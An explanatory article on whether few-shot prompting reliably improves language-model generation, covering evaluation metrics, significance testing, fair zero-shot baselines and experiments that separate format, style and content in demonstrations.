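# Does few-shot prompting reliably improve text written by language models? Significance, metrics and languages

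## Few-shot prompting and how generated text is scored

Few-shot prompting means including a few worked examples of a task in a language model's prompt, the text the model receives before it writes, to get it to do that task. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. The examples change the model's predictions but not its weights (the numbers set by training), so the effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt. Researchers also call the method in-context learning. People use it for translations, summaries, headlines and dialogue, usually because they believe the examples improve the output.

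### A prompt with and without examples

Take a translation from German. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples:

```
Translate the German sentence into English.

German: Der Zug nach Bremen fällt heute aus.
English:
```

A two-shot prompt puts two finished translations in front of the same sentence:

```
Translate the German sentence into English.

German: Das Museum ist montags geschlossen.
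English: The museum is closed on Mondays.

German: Wir haben den Schlüssel verloren.
English: We have lost the key.

German: Der Zug nach Bremen fällt heute aus.
English:
```

Each finished pair is a demonstration, and a k-shot prompt has k of them. The sentence about the train is the test item, the input used to test the model. Everything around the sentences (the instruction, the labels "German:" and "English:", the blank lines) is the template. Templates can be very plain. Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, used "Summarize the following article:" for summaries and "Verbalize:" for turning structured data into sentences, and translated both for other languages.

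How much the two demonstrations matter probably depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the zero-shot prompt above, it may write the English sentence, but it may also write a second German one, since either could come next. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following instructions, so it already treats the first line as a request and needs the demonstrations less. Maynez and colleagues describe one such pair from OpenAI, in which code-davinci-002 is the base model and InstructGPT adds training on answers that people wrote and on outputs that people vetted.

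### The 2020 result

Few-shot prompting became famous through a base model, OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then unusually large at 175 billion parameters (the individual weights). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. They claimed that large models learn tasks from examples in the prompt, that larger ones do it better, and that the results sometimes rival those of models trained specially for the task.

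In the CoQA test, a model reads a passage and answers a series of connected questions about it. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with human answers on a scale of 0 to 100. *CoQA* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports a human score of 88.8 on the test data.

To judge whether the last gain, from 84.0 to 85.0, would hold up on other questions, a reader would need to know how many questions the averages cover and how much the change in score varies from one question to the next. CoQA's development set, which is used for trying things out, has 500 passages and its test set has 700, with about 15 questions per passage. Over the development set's roughly 7,500 questions, one point of F1 is equivalent to 75 answers going from no credit to full credit, so the gain may well be real. But the questions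 about each passage build on earlier ones, so they provide less information than 7,500 unrelated questions would.

Brown and colleagues report no error bars for the CoQA scores, but for ANLI, a classification test, they give a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points on 1,500 items. They also drew the demonstrations at random, usually a new set for each test item. This keeps the average from depending on one lucky set of examples, though a second run would draw different ones and produce a slightly different score. The published figures therefore make the last point plausible but don't settle it.

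Even in 2020, demonstrations did not always help. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Results were still mixed in 2026. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that three demonstrations helped most models with summaries and question answering but worsened their results on mathematical and scientific reasoning. Such reasoning is not text generation in the sense that matters here, but the result shows that demonstrations can help on some tasks and hurt on others.

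### What the scores reward

Most automatic scores are reference-based: they measure how closely an output resembles a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. CoQA's F1 is about the simplest, and easy to work out by hand. Suppose the reference for the train sentence is "The train to Bremen is cancelled today" and a model writes "The train to Bremen will not run today." The rules drop articles and punctuation, which leaves six words in the reference and seven in the output. Four words match: *train*, *to*, *Bremen*, *today*. Precision, the share of the output's words that occur in the reference, is 4/7. Recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the output, is 4/6. F1 is their harmonic mean:

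F1 = 2 × 4 / (7 + 6) = 0.615, or about 62 out of 100.

Suppose another model writes "The train to Bremen is late today." Five of its six words match, so it scores 83. This translation is wrong, but it scores higher than the first one, which is correct. CoQA reduces the problem by collecting four human answers to each question and counting the best match. Its answers are also short, averaging 2.7 words, and the problem is larger for whole sentences.

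The scores that turn up most often in studies of few-shot prompting are these:

- BLEU rewards an output whose words and short phrases also occur in the reference, provided that the output is not too short.
- chrF rewards shared runs of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still earns part of its credit. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) recommends it for languages with many word forms.
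- ROUGE-L rewards the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It belongs to a family of scores that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for summaries and that lean towards recall.
- METEOR rewards single-word matches and, in the scheme of Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, interprets "match" generously: a shared stem or a synonym counts.
- TER rewards an output that needs little editing. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A study of translation edit rate with targeted human annotation*, define it as the amount of editing a person would have to do to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better.
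- BERTScore rewards words whose embeddings lie close to those of the reference's words. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a language model represents a word in its context, and words of similar meaning tend to get similar lists.
- SARI, a score for text simplification, rewards keeping, adding and deleting the right words, judged against both the original sentence and the reference.
- An LLM judge is a language model that rates outputs against a written rubric. It rewards whatever the rubric names, as far as the judging model can detect it.
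- Human ratings reward what the raters can see and what the instructions tell them to look for.

BLEU deserves a closer look because so many results depend on it. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, start from precision, and then guard against an obvious trick. The output "the the the the the the the" has perfect precision against "The cat is on the mat", since every word of it occurs there. BLEU therefore caps the credit for each word at the number of times a single reference contains it, here two, and the precision falls to 2/7. The same count for pairs, triples and runs of four words gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. The score is their geometric mean times a brevity penalty:

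BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the output's length and r is the reference's. BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, so it is not an average of sentence scores. It also depends heavily on the number of references. The same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. BLEU scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

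Precision and recall can favor different outputs. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives the example of a terse output that captures the main event, which scores fairly well on ROUGE-L but loses points on BLEU because it is short.

LLM judges vary too. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) compares judges that give one overall verdict, judges that follow a rubric, and judges that mark individual errors. Some of these judges need no reference. Human ratings depend heavily on who the raters are. Papineni and colleagues had ten native English speakers rate the readability of translations from Chinese from 1 to 5. These raters clearly preferred one of two human translators, but ten Chinese speakers who could read the originals found the two indistinguishable.

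A "point" also means something different on each scale. Most papers now report BLEU and chrF from 0 to 100 and ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore from 0 to 1. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), a study of summaries, counts two outputs as tied when they differ by less than 2 points of BLEU, 0.05 of ROUGE-L or 0.02 of BERTScore. These thresholds are rules of thumb about the size of a difference and don't show whether it would recur in new data.

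### P-values and confidence intervals

In 2002, Papineni and colleagues used their own metric to score two of their translation systems on 500 sentences. The systems scored 0.083 and 0.093, a gap of one point on the 0-to-100 scale common today. To check whether another 500 sentences would give the same ranking, they split the test set into 20 blocks and scored both systems on each block. The gap was consistent enough across the blocks to be statistically significant.

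A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two prompts were equally good. People often misread it as the probability that the prompts are equally good, so they take a large p-value as proof that the examples had no effect.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of classification, shows why that second step fails. On 200 test items, the gain from demonstrations had a p-value of 0.23 for a Gemini model and 0.12 for GPT-4o-mini, neither significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. But by the paper's calculation, a test would need about 700 items to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.04 to 0.05 F1 if it exists. With 200 items, the study could easily have missed a useful gain.

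A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference 95% of the time if a study were repeated many times. People often wrongly conclude that a particular range has a 95% chance of containing the true difference, or that there is no difference if the range includes zero.

Another classification study, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), compared a zero-shot system with a model trained on data from the same domain. The average difference (zero-shot minus trained) was −0.009, with a 90% interval from −0.040 to 0.007. This interval rules out the zero-shot system being better by more than 0.02 but not its being worse by that much, so the paper correctly calls the result inconclusive.

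### What the claim leaves open

"Few-shot prompting reliably improves generation" sounds like one claim. To test it, someone has to fill in at least four blanks.

The natural baseline for few-shot prompting is zero-shot prompting, where the same model does the same task with an instruction and no demonstrations, but the baseline used in practice can differ from this. The CoQA prompt that Brown and colleagues print already contains earlier questions from the same conversation with their answers, so their "zero-shot" prompts usually contained, in effect, a few worked examples. For translation, they also changed the template. The zero-shot prompt was phrased as a question ("What is the … translation of …"), while the prompts with demonstrations put the sentence and its translation on either side of an equals sign. Adding one demonstration raised scores by more than 7 BLEU on average, but an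 unknown part of that gain came from the new template.

Any claim that few-shot prompting improves text depends on a measure of quality. Maynez and colleagues warn that overlap metrics are "not calibrated for few-shot learning", because they penalise an output whose style differs from that of the references, whatever its quality. Demonstrations usually come from the same dataset as the references, so a gain in BLEU or ROUGE-L may mean better text, or only text that looks more like the dataset.

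Whether few-shot prompting "reliably" improves text has to be judged from a sample. The useful measure is the paired difference, which is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score on the same test item. The improvement is reliable across items if the average difference would stay above zero on new ones. Reliability across new demonstrations, a second run or another model is a separate matter, which a study that varied only the items cannot show.

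"Generation" covers many tasks, metrics and languages. Brown and colleagues found that moving from zero-shot to few-shot prompting raised translation scores by 13.4 to 19.6 BLEU into English and by 5.1 to 7.4 out of English. The other languages were French, German and Romanian, none of which is low-resource, meaning that little text is available for training models. A study needs many comparisons to support a claim about generation in general. Comparisons that together support one claim form a family of tests, and the researcher must control their errors together. Nine metrics in ten languages make ninety comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, four or five of them would be significant on average even if the demonstrations had no effect.

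## Which zero-shot prompt the examples are compared with

A few-shot gain is the score with demonstrations minus the score without them, so it can be large because the first is high or because the second is low. A bare instruction often scores low for reasons unrelated to the content of the answer. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question in German about how many companies a stock exchange listed in August 2009. Without demonstrations, the model writes "Es waren 374 Firmen gelistet" ("374 companies were listed"). This is correct, but if the reference is just "374", only one of the five words matches, so F1 = 2 × 1 / (1 + 5) = 0.33, or 33 out of 100. When the prompt for the English version of the question includes a demonstration with a one-word answer ("Broncos"), the model writes "374", which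 scores 100. The demonstration is about American football, so it only shows how short an answer should be.

Chatty openings lower scores in the same way. Zhang and colleagues saw zero-shot outputs that began "Sure! I can help you with that" or went on to explain the answer. Extra length also limits the score of a summary. A summary that contains every word of the reference but is twice as long can reach an F1 of at most 67.

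Correcting the scoring script can also repair such losses, without demonstrations. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a study of mathematical reasoning. They prompted models to put the final answer in a box, but common scoring scripts took the last number in the output instead. Scored that way, zero-shot prompts did worse than few-shot prompts on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Once the script read the number in the box, zero-shot prompts did as well or better for recent strong models. Some weaker and older models, such as Llama 2 7B, still gained from examples.

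### Five models in 56 languages

Zhang and colleagues tested two base models, XGLM and Llama 2, and three instruction-tuned models, Llama 2-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six of their nine datasets test classification and three test generation. In XQuAD and TyDiQA, the model copies a short answer from a passage, and in MAFAND it translates between English and 14 African languages. Together the nine datasets cover 56 languages.

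Each prompt had 0, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations, or at most 4 for question answering, because the passages are long. The demonstrations were in the language of the test item and the templates were in English. The researchers drew the demonstrations at random using three random seeds (numbers that fix the draw), except for GPT-4, which had a single run. All models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. To save money, they limited the test sample for the instruction-tuned models to 200 items.

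The table gives the average scores on the generation tasks with no demonstrations and with four. The translation scores are chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

| Model | XQuAD (F1) | TyDiQA (F1) | Out of English (chrF++) | Into English (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 18.2 → 25.8 | 26.0 → 30.1 | 0.8 → 7.8 | 1.9 → 14.4 |
| Llama 2 | 15.3 → 31.1 | 16.8 → 34.8 | 10.1 → 15.1 | 11.3 → 21.6 |
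| Llama 2-Chat | 18.8 → 38.9 | 20.3 → 40.0 | 18.8 → 20.8 | 25.5 → 28.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3 → 68.2 | 48.5 → 64.8 | 27.4 → 28.5 | 37.8 → 39.6 |
| GPT-4 | 44.0 → 73.2 | 47.0 → 72.8 | 32.7 → 33.9 | 45.3 → 47.7 |

Every average rose, but the three instruction-tuned models gained 16 to 29 points on question answering and only 1 to 3 on translation. The two scales aren't equivalent, but we would expect this pattern if most of the question-answering gain came from format, because a few extra words lower the score of a one-word answer much more than that of a full sentence. GPT-4's zero-shot scores also fit this explanation. It was the best translator of the five, yet without demonstrations it scored slightly below GPT-3.5 on both question-answering sets, probably because it found at least as many of the answers but used more words to give them.

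Results on classification were mixed. For Llama 2, four demonstrations raised accuracy from 32.7% to 43.1% on AfriSenti, where the task is to classify the sentiment of tweets in African languages. They lowered it from 44.3% to 40.5% on XNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Where demonstrations helped, the gains levelled off at two to four demonstrations.

Averages over languages also hide large differences between them. On PAWS-X, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, four demonstrations raised Llama 2's accuracy by 2.3 points in Japanese and 1.3 in Korean but lowered it by 10.3 in English.

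Two other models, BLOOMZ and mT0, did worse with demonstrations in every case. Their developers had trained them on many existing datasets, including XQuAD and TyDiQA, using prompts without examples, so the zero-shot prompt resembled the prompts they were trained on.

### Stating the format in the template

To test whether demonstrations affected only the format of the output, Zhang and colleagues wrote what they call formatting-focused templates. The original question-answering template already included an instruction to give the answer as it appears in the passage. The new template added that the answer should "be a single entity, name, or number, not a sentence", and repeated this after the question with the words "This is very important".

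With this template and no demonstrations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher on both question-answering sets than they had with the original template and four demonstrations. With the original template, the demonstrations had added 22.9 points to GPT-3.5's XQuAD score and 29.2 to GPT-4's. Adding a sentence or two of instruction instead raised both scores by more.

That comparison is also uneven, because the better template helps the few-shot prompt too. With four demonstrations, it raised GPT-3.5's XQuAD score from 68.2 to 72.2 and GPT-4's from 73.2 to 79.3. A fairer comparison uses the better template for both prompts. The paper shows the new zero-shot scores only in a plot, but its printed figures set an upper limit on how much demonstrations add. GPT-3.5 scored above 68.2 without demonstrations and 72.2 with them, so they added less than 4.0 points, down from 22.9 with the original template.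 For GPT-4 the limit is 6.1 points, down from 29.2. On TyDiQA the limits are 5.7 points for GPT-3.5, down from 16.3, and 5.5 for GPT-4, down from 25.8. Most of the original gain was therefore available without examples, though demonstrations may still add a little.

The result did not extend to Llama 2-Chat, which gained less from the new template. On XQuAD, it still needed demonstrations in most languages, though not in Greek or Hindi. For the two GPT models, the zero-shot prompt with the new template matched or beat few-shot prompting in most XQuAD languages. The new template made performance worse in a few cases: GPT-3.5 became less accurate at classifying the sentiment of tweets in Igbo and Mozambican Portuguese.

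Zhang and colleagues conclude that the importance of demonstrations "might be overestimated". Their evidence is strong for short answers copied from a passage. But they didn't try formatting-focused templates on translation, the only task in the study that calls for whole sentences of new text. They also didn't test summaries or dialogue, where the right format is much harder to describe in one sentence.

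### Demonstrations with wrong answers

If demonstrations mainly show the format, wrong answers in the right format should work almost as well as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing each demonstration's answer with a random one from elsewhere in the demonstration data. The table shows how many points each model lost when its four demonstrations had random answers instead of correct ones.

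| Model | XQuAD | TyDiQA | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 24.6 | 26.6 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 5.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

On XQuAD, wrong answers in the demonstrations lowered Llama 2's score by 26.7 points to 4.4, well below its zero-shot score of 15.3. GPT-3.5 lost only 5.5 points. Its score of 62.7 was still 17.4 points above zero-shot, so it kept about three quarters of the benefit of demonstrations. With the formatting-focused template, GPT-4 scored 79.8 with wrong answers and 79.3 with right ones.

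The translation results are less clear. GPT-3.5 gained 1.1 points from four correct demonstrations when translating out of English, but when the demonstrations contained wrong translations, its score fell by 1.4 points, to slightly below zero-shot. So the content of the demonstrations did matter in translation, although the differences are small. The choice of baseline matters when a gain remains despite wrong answers, because a better instruction might also produce that gain.

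### Which of these results were tested for significance

The paper marks statistical significance only for the loss from wrong answers. For the four models with three runs, all 16 losses on generation tasks are significant at the 0.05 level, as are 8 of the 24 differences on classification. GPT-4 has no significance marks because it ran only once. The paper doesn't name the statistical test.

The main comparison, few-shot against zero-shot, has no significance test. Like the experiment with templates, it relies on averages and standard deviations over the three seeds. The lack of a test hardly matters for question answering, because GPT-3.5's gain on XQuAD is 22.9 points and the standard deviation of its few-shot score is 0.36.

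It matters more for translation. GPT-3.5 gained 1.1 points when translating out of English, with a standard deviation of 0.01. That standard deviation measures only how much the score changes when the researchers draw other demonstrations and test them on the same sentences, not whether the gain would recur on new sentences. GPT-4 gained the same amount in a single run, so even the variation between draws is unknown.

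The researchers also caution that the models may have been trained on some of the test sets, in which case the prompt might only cue a task they had already learned. They add that automatic scoring did not credit some answers that a person would accept.

### Results from newer models

All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so they are several generations old. Later studies have mostly also found that a good instruction shrinks the gain from examples, but in some cases the examples had an effect that the instruction did not.

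The closest match for summaries is in *TSM-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia. To produce realistic machine-written text, Quaremba, Black and colleagues first compared several prompts on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, with 270 texts for each task and language. For summarisation, the minimal prompt contained little more than a request for a summary and a word limit. The detailed prompt also defined a Wikipedia lead section (the opening summary of an article) and explained what belongs in it. The few-shot prompts added one to three pairs of articles and leads from Wikipedia's featured articles.

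The table shows how much one demonstration appears to add, depending on which zero-shot prompt it is compared with. All scores run from 0 to 1. QAFactEval measures factual accuracy.

| Language | Metric | Gain over minimal prompt | Gain over detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | BLEU | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| English | ROUGE-L | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| English | QAFactEval | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Portuguese | BLEU | +0.05 | 0.00 |
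| Portuguese | ROUGE-L | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Portuguese | QAFactEval | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vietnamese | BLEU | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Vietnamese | ROUGE-L | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Vietnamese | QAFactEval | 0.00 | +0.02 |

A demonstration appears to improve summaries in all three languages when compared with the minimal prompt alone. Compared with the detailed instruction, it still increases overlap in English but makes almost no difference in the other two languages. Quaremba and colleagues write that few-shot prompting "only marginally improves over Instruction", and a second or third demonstration didn't change that. They report no significance tests for these comparisons, so the small differences in the last column could easily be noise.

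Every prompt included the word limit, which seems to be based on the length of the human-written lead, so even the minimal prompt produced summaries of about the right length. This makes the comparison stricter than most, because without the limit the apparent gain from demonstrations might have been larger.

In one task from the same study, a detailed instruction was no substitute for examples. The model had to rewrite biased Wikipedia sentences neutrally, and the prompt specified "as few changes as possible" without defining how few. Adding Wikipedia's neutrality policy to the prompt left the English BLEU score almost unchanged (0.35 to 0.36). Adding five examples as well raised it to 0.55. Human editors had deleted only 14% of the words and added 7%, and Quaremba and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the examples to edit just as lightly.

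It is uncertain whether the rewritten sentences were also more neutral. The share of outputs that automatic classifiers labelled neutral fell from 0.94 to 0.91 in English, but rose from 0.88 to 0.91 in Portuguese and from 0.79 to 0.84 in Vietnamese. In tests, the classifiers were right only 73%, 63% and 58% of the time, respectively, so these results are weak evidence either way.

In a study of tone, adding an instruction helped more than choosing examples closer to the test sentence. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, translated English sentences into five languages with Gemma 3, an instruction-tuned model from Google. An LLM judge rated from 0 to 100 how well each translation suited its audience and purpose. For the 12-billion-parameter version, replacing three fixed examples with five that resembled the test sentence raised the average score by 2.9 points.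 Keeping the fixed examples and adding an instruction such as "Translate as a casual, sarcastic message between female friends" raised it by 11.1 points.

Every prompt in this comparison contained some demonstrations, so it is not a zero-shot comparison. The judge also saw the instruction when rating, which favours prompts that include it. Still, it seems reasonable that a short description shows who is talking to whom when five similar sentences don't.

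The strongest case for demonstrations is translation into languages with little training data. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) used a zero-shot prompt that already told the model to give only the translation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average chrF++ score from English into ten such languages rose from 28.7 without demonstrations to 32.6 with one randomly chosen demonstration, 34.4 with five and 41.7 with 1,000. The levelling-off that Zhang and colleagues saw at two to four demonstrations, in a study that tested no more than eight, is therefore not a general rule.

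Even here, the gain from the first demonstration depends on the baseline. One language, Tamazight, accounts for 63% of the average gain, with a score that rose from 2.6 to 27.2. Without Tamazight, the average gain is 1.6 points. Lu and colleagues examined the outputs and found that without a demonstration the model wrote valid Tamazight in the Latin alphabet, while the references use the Tifinagh script. One example was enough to make it switch scripts. The template named the language but apparently not the script, and the researchers tried no other template, so nobody knows whether adding "in Tifinagh script" would have had the same effect.

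### What a good template costs

People still have reason to use examples, because writing a good template also takes work. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs after seeing how the zero-shot outputs went wrong, and a person with a new task has to find that out first. Someone who only wants good output and already has a few finished translations or headlines can paste them into the prompt in a minute and may get the same result.

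Some instructions also need labelled data, meaning inputs with known correct answers. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024), which studies automatic prompt tuning mostly on reasoning tasks, compared repeatedly rewriting the instruction with repeatedly searching for better demonstrations, using roughly the same amount of computation for each. Both methods need labelled examples to check progress. In the large majority of cases, an untuned instruction with well-chosen demonstrations beat a tuned instruction without them. The paper also points out that a prompt tuned on labelled data is not comparable to a true zero-shot prompt, which needs none.

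Models don't always follow a stated format. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that take audio as input, with prompts that spelled out the required format. One example raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 66.8% to 98.0% for one model and from 60.1% to 98.6% for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash already reached 98.7% without examples, and Qwen2-Audio reached only 57.1% even with several examples. Small models can also have trouble with longer instructions. When Merx and colleagues gave longer instructions to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the share of Javanese outputs that were in the wrong language or not translations at all rose from 7.0% to 45.5%. Similar demonstrations were safer in that case.

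Demonstrations make every request longer, and in question answering each one includes a whole passage. A multilingual system may also need demonstrations in every language, whereas Zhang and colleagues could use one English template for all the languages in XQuAD by changing the language's name. Which approach takes fewer resources probably depends on what the user already has.

### A fair baseline

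Two different questions are easy to mix up here. A user with a working prompt may want to know whether adding examples will improve it, and for that the existing prompt is the right baseline, however bare it is. A researcher who claims that examples improve text in a way that instructions cannot needs a stronger one. A zero-shot baseline is fair for that second purpose if it meets three conditions:

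1. **Equal tuning effort.** The researcher tries as many wordings of the zero-shot instruction as versions of the few-shot prompt, and may use the same labelled data for both. An improved template goes into both prompts.
2. **A stated output format.** The instruction specifies the length, the language and script, and what to leave out, and the scoring program expects the same format.
3. **Identical decoding settings.** Both prompts run on the same model with the same temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the same limit on output length.

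The original templates in Zhang and colleagues' study don't meet the second condition. The templates for five of the six classification datasets also include an instruction to answer "in the same format as the examples below". The paper gives no separate zero-shot wording, so the zero-shot prompts apparently referred to examples that weren't there. The question-answering and translation templates don't have this problem.

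Identical settings can still affect the two prompts differently. For question answering, Zhang and colleagues stopped the instruction-tuned models after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long preamble could use up much of the limit before the answer appeared. This is another reason to state the format as well.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, by Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), comes close to meeting all three conditions, although its six datasets test classification and reasoning. They ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 on the same 200 test items per dataset for every prompt, and their zero-shot prompts stated the required output format. They also gave an automatic prompt optimiser the same number of labelled examples as the few-shot prompts contained (100, 200 or 300).

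Average accuracy was 74.5% with the plain zero-shot prompt, 74.0% to 74.3% with the optimised instructions and 76.9% to 77.8% with demonstrations. Here the labelled examples helped more in the prompt than when used to rewrite the instruction, though the optimiser had only three rounds and a stronger one might have done better. The advantage of demonstrations varied by task. On arithmetic questions, 100 demonstrations raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the plain zero-shot prompt scored highest, at 90.0%.

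The significance tests in that study compare the best prompt on each dataset with the second best, and none of the differences is significant. The top two prompts often both included examples, so these tests don't directly show whether prompts with examples beat the zero-shot prompt. Showing that would require testing the few-shot score against the zero-shot score on the same items.

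## What the examples teach: format, style or knowledge

A good instruction can replace examples when the answers are short, but it couldn't do so for light edits to Wikipedia sentences. The likely reason is that an example conveys several kinds of information, and some are easier to put into an instruction than others. Suppose a prompt pairs "Das Museum ist montags geschlossen" with "The museum is closed on Mondays." A model could pick up four things from this pair:

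- Output format: the answer is a single English sentence with no introduction or explanation.
- Style and vocabulary: the English is plain and literal, and the writer prefers "closed" to "shut".
- The input-output mapping: the output means the same as the input, so the task is to translate the sentence and not, for instance, to reply to it.
- New facts: *montags* means "on Mondays". This is no use to a model that knows German, but the same kind of fact could help with a language that the model has hardly seen.

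An ordinary demonstration supplies all four at once, so comparing few-shot and zero-shot scores can't show which of them helped. To separate the four, researchers change the demonstrations to remove some of the information and keep the rest.

| Change to the demonstrations | What the model can still learn from them |
|---|---|
| Give each input the output of another example | Format and style |
| Scramble the words of each input | Format, style and a rough version of the mapping |
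| Scramble the words of each output | Language, layout and vocabulary, but also a wrong word order |
| Show an output without its input | Format and style |
| Put random text of the same length in their place | Nothing, so any effect comes from length or from the disturbance |
| Disguise the whole language with a cipher | Everything, but the model can't fall back on what it already knows |

If changing the examples doesn't lower the score, the information removed by the change probably contributed little. A drop is harder to interpret, because the altered examples may also teach the model something wrong.

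### Damaging one side of a translation

In *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) tried several of these changes on news translation between English and German or Russian, in both directions. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a long-outdated version of GPT-3. They scored the translations with COMET-QE, which estimates quality from the source sentence and the translation, without a reference translation. COMET-QE can give high scores to untranslated sentences, so they treated outputs in the source language as empty.

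Scrambling the words on the source side of the demonstrations had little or no effect, but scrambling the target side lowered scores to well below zero-shot, and they fell further as the number of demonstrations grew. Swapping translations between demonstrations also lowered scores when there were several demonstrations. A slightly newer model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, scored 34.2 from English into German with intact demonstrations, 35.2 with scrambled sources and 25.5 with scrambled targets. These experiments used only 100 sentences per direction, so the one-point rise may be noise, but the large drop recurred in all four directions and in several models.

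Raunak and colleagues found that scrambling the target side of demonstrations lowered quality more than scrambling the source side, and they conclude that the output text is the most important part of a demonstration. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the model has to write target text, so scrambled targets give it a bad pattern to imitate and scrambled sources don't. The drop shows that models copy the form of the outputs, including their faults, but it doesn't show that intact demonstrations help because their outputs are well formed.

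A second experiment addresses that question more directly by adding text to the zero-shot prompt. In Zero-Shot-Context, the model first writes its own context to indicate what the output should look like, then translates with that context in the prompt. In a simpler version, the researchers inserted one random sentence in the target language, without a source sentence. The table gives the scores for text-davinci-002 from English into each language.

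| Prompt | German: COMET-QE | German: BLEU | German: chrF | Russian: COMET-QE | Russian: BLEU | Russian: chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 32.29 | 22.6 | 54.3 | 35.39 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| One random target sentence | 36.10 | – | – | 37.86 | – | – |
| Zero-Shot-Context | 37.65 | 23.1 | 55.4 | 40.67 | 18.8 | 48.7 |
| 1 demonstration | 39.92 | 22.4 | 54.1 | 37.92 | 20.5 | 50.1 |
| 2 demonstrations | 39.04 | 24.7 | 56.6 | 39.35 | 19.3 | 50.0 |
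| 4 demonstrations | 40.36 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 39.25 | 20.2 | 50.1 |

Prompting with one German sentence, without its source text, raised COMET-QE by 3.8 points, nearly half of the 8.1 points gained with four full demonstrations. For Russian, the gains were 2.5 points with one sentence and 3.9 with four demonstrations. A sentence without its source can't show how to map source text to a translation, so a good part of the gain on this metric must have come from format and style.

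The baseline was also weak, because the standard prompt had only the names of the two languages as labels. Raunak and colleagues report that Zero-Shot-Context considerably reduced the number of outputs in the wrong language, but a plain instruction to answer in German might have achieved some of that reduction. BLEU and chrF changed much less than COMET-QE, and for Russian both fell with Zero-Shot-Context.

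*An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* (Chitale, Gala and Dabre, 2024) repeated the comparison more widely, with six models of about 7 billion parameters and full test sets in 12 translation directions. Damage to the target side usually reduced translation quality more than damage to the source side, but BLOOMZ and ALMA were also sensitive to source-side damage. Llama 2 7B did better with damaged demonstrations than with clean ones, which the earlier study gave no reason to expect.

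Demonstrations with the right target language but a different source language worked almost as well as demonstrations from the correct pair. Examples with a different source language show the format and style, and that the task is translation, but they contain no facts about the language of the test sentence. So new facts seem to have contributed little for these models and languages.

### Separating length from content

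Demonstrations also make a prompt longer, and length alone can change how a model processes the input. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured this effect in 12 open-weight models on two classification tasks, sorting Ukrainian news by topic and predicting the outcome of Ukrainian court cases. Demonstrations made the prompts five to eight times longer. Among the ten models that gave usable answers, the demonstrations raised accuracy an average of 24 points on the news task and 3.4 points on the court cases.

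Ovcharov compared the hidden state (the list of numbers that a model has computed by the point where it must answer) under three prompts: zero-shot, few-shot, and one with random text of the same length in place of the demonstrations. The shift between two states is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. Subtracting the shift that random text causes leaves the part due to what the demonstrations contain:

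content shift = few-shot shift − random-text shift

For Llama 3.3 70B, the few-shot shift was 0.319 and the random-text shift was 0.252, so random text reproduced 79% of the change. For Granite 3.1 8B, the shifts were 0.610 and 0.087, so random text reproduced only 14%. Across the twelve models, the share ranged from 11% to 79% and was below 40% for nine of them, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 40% to 79%.

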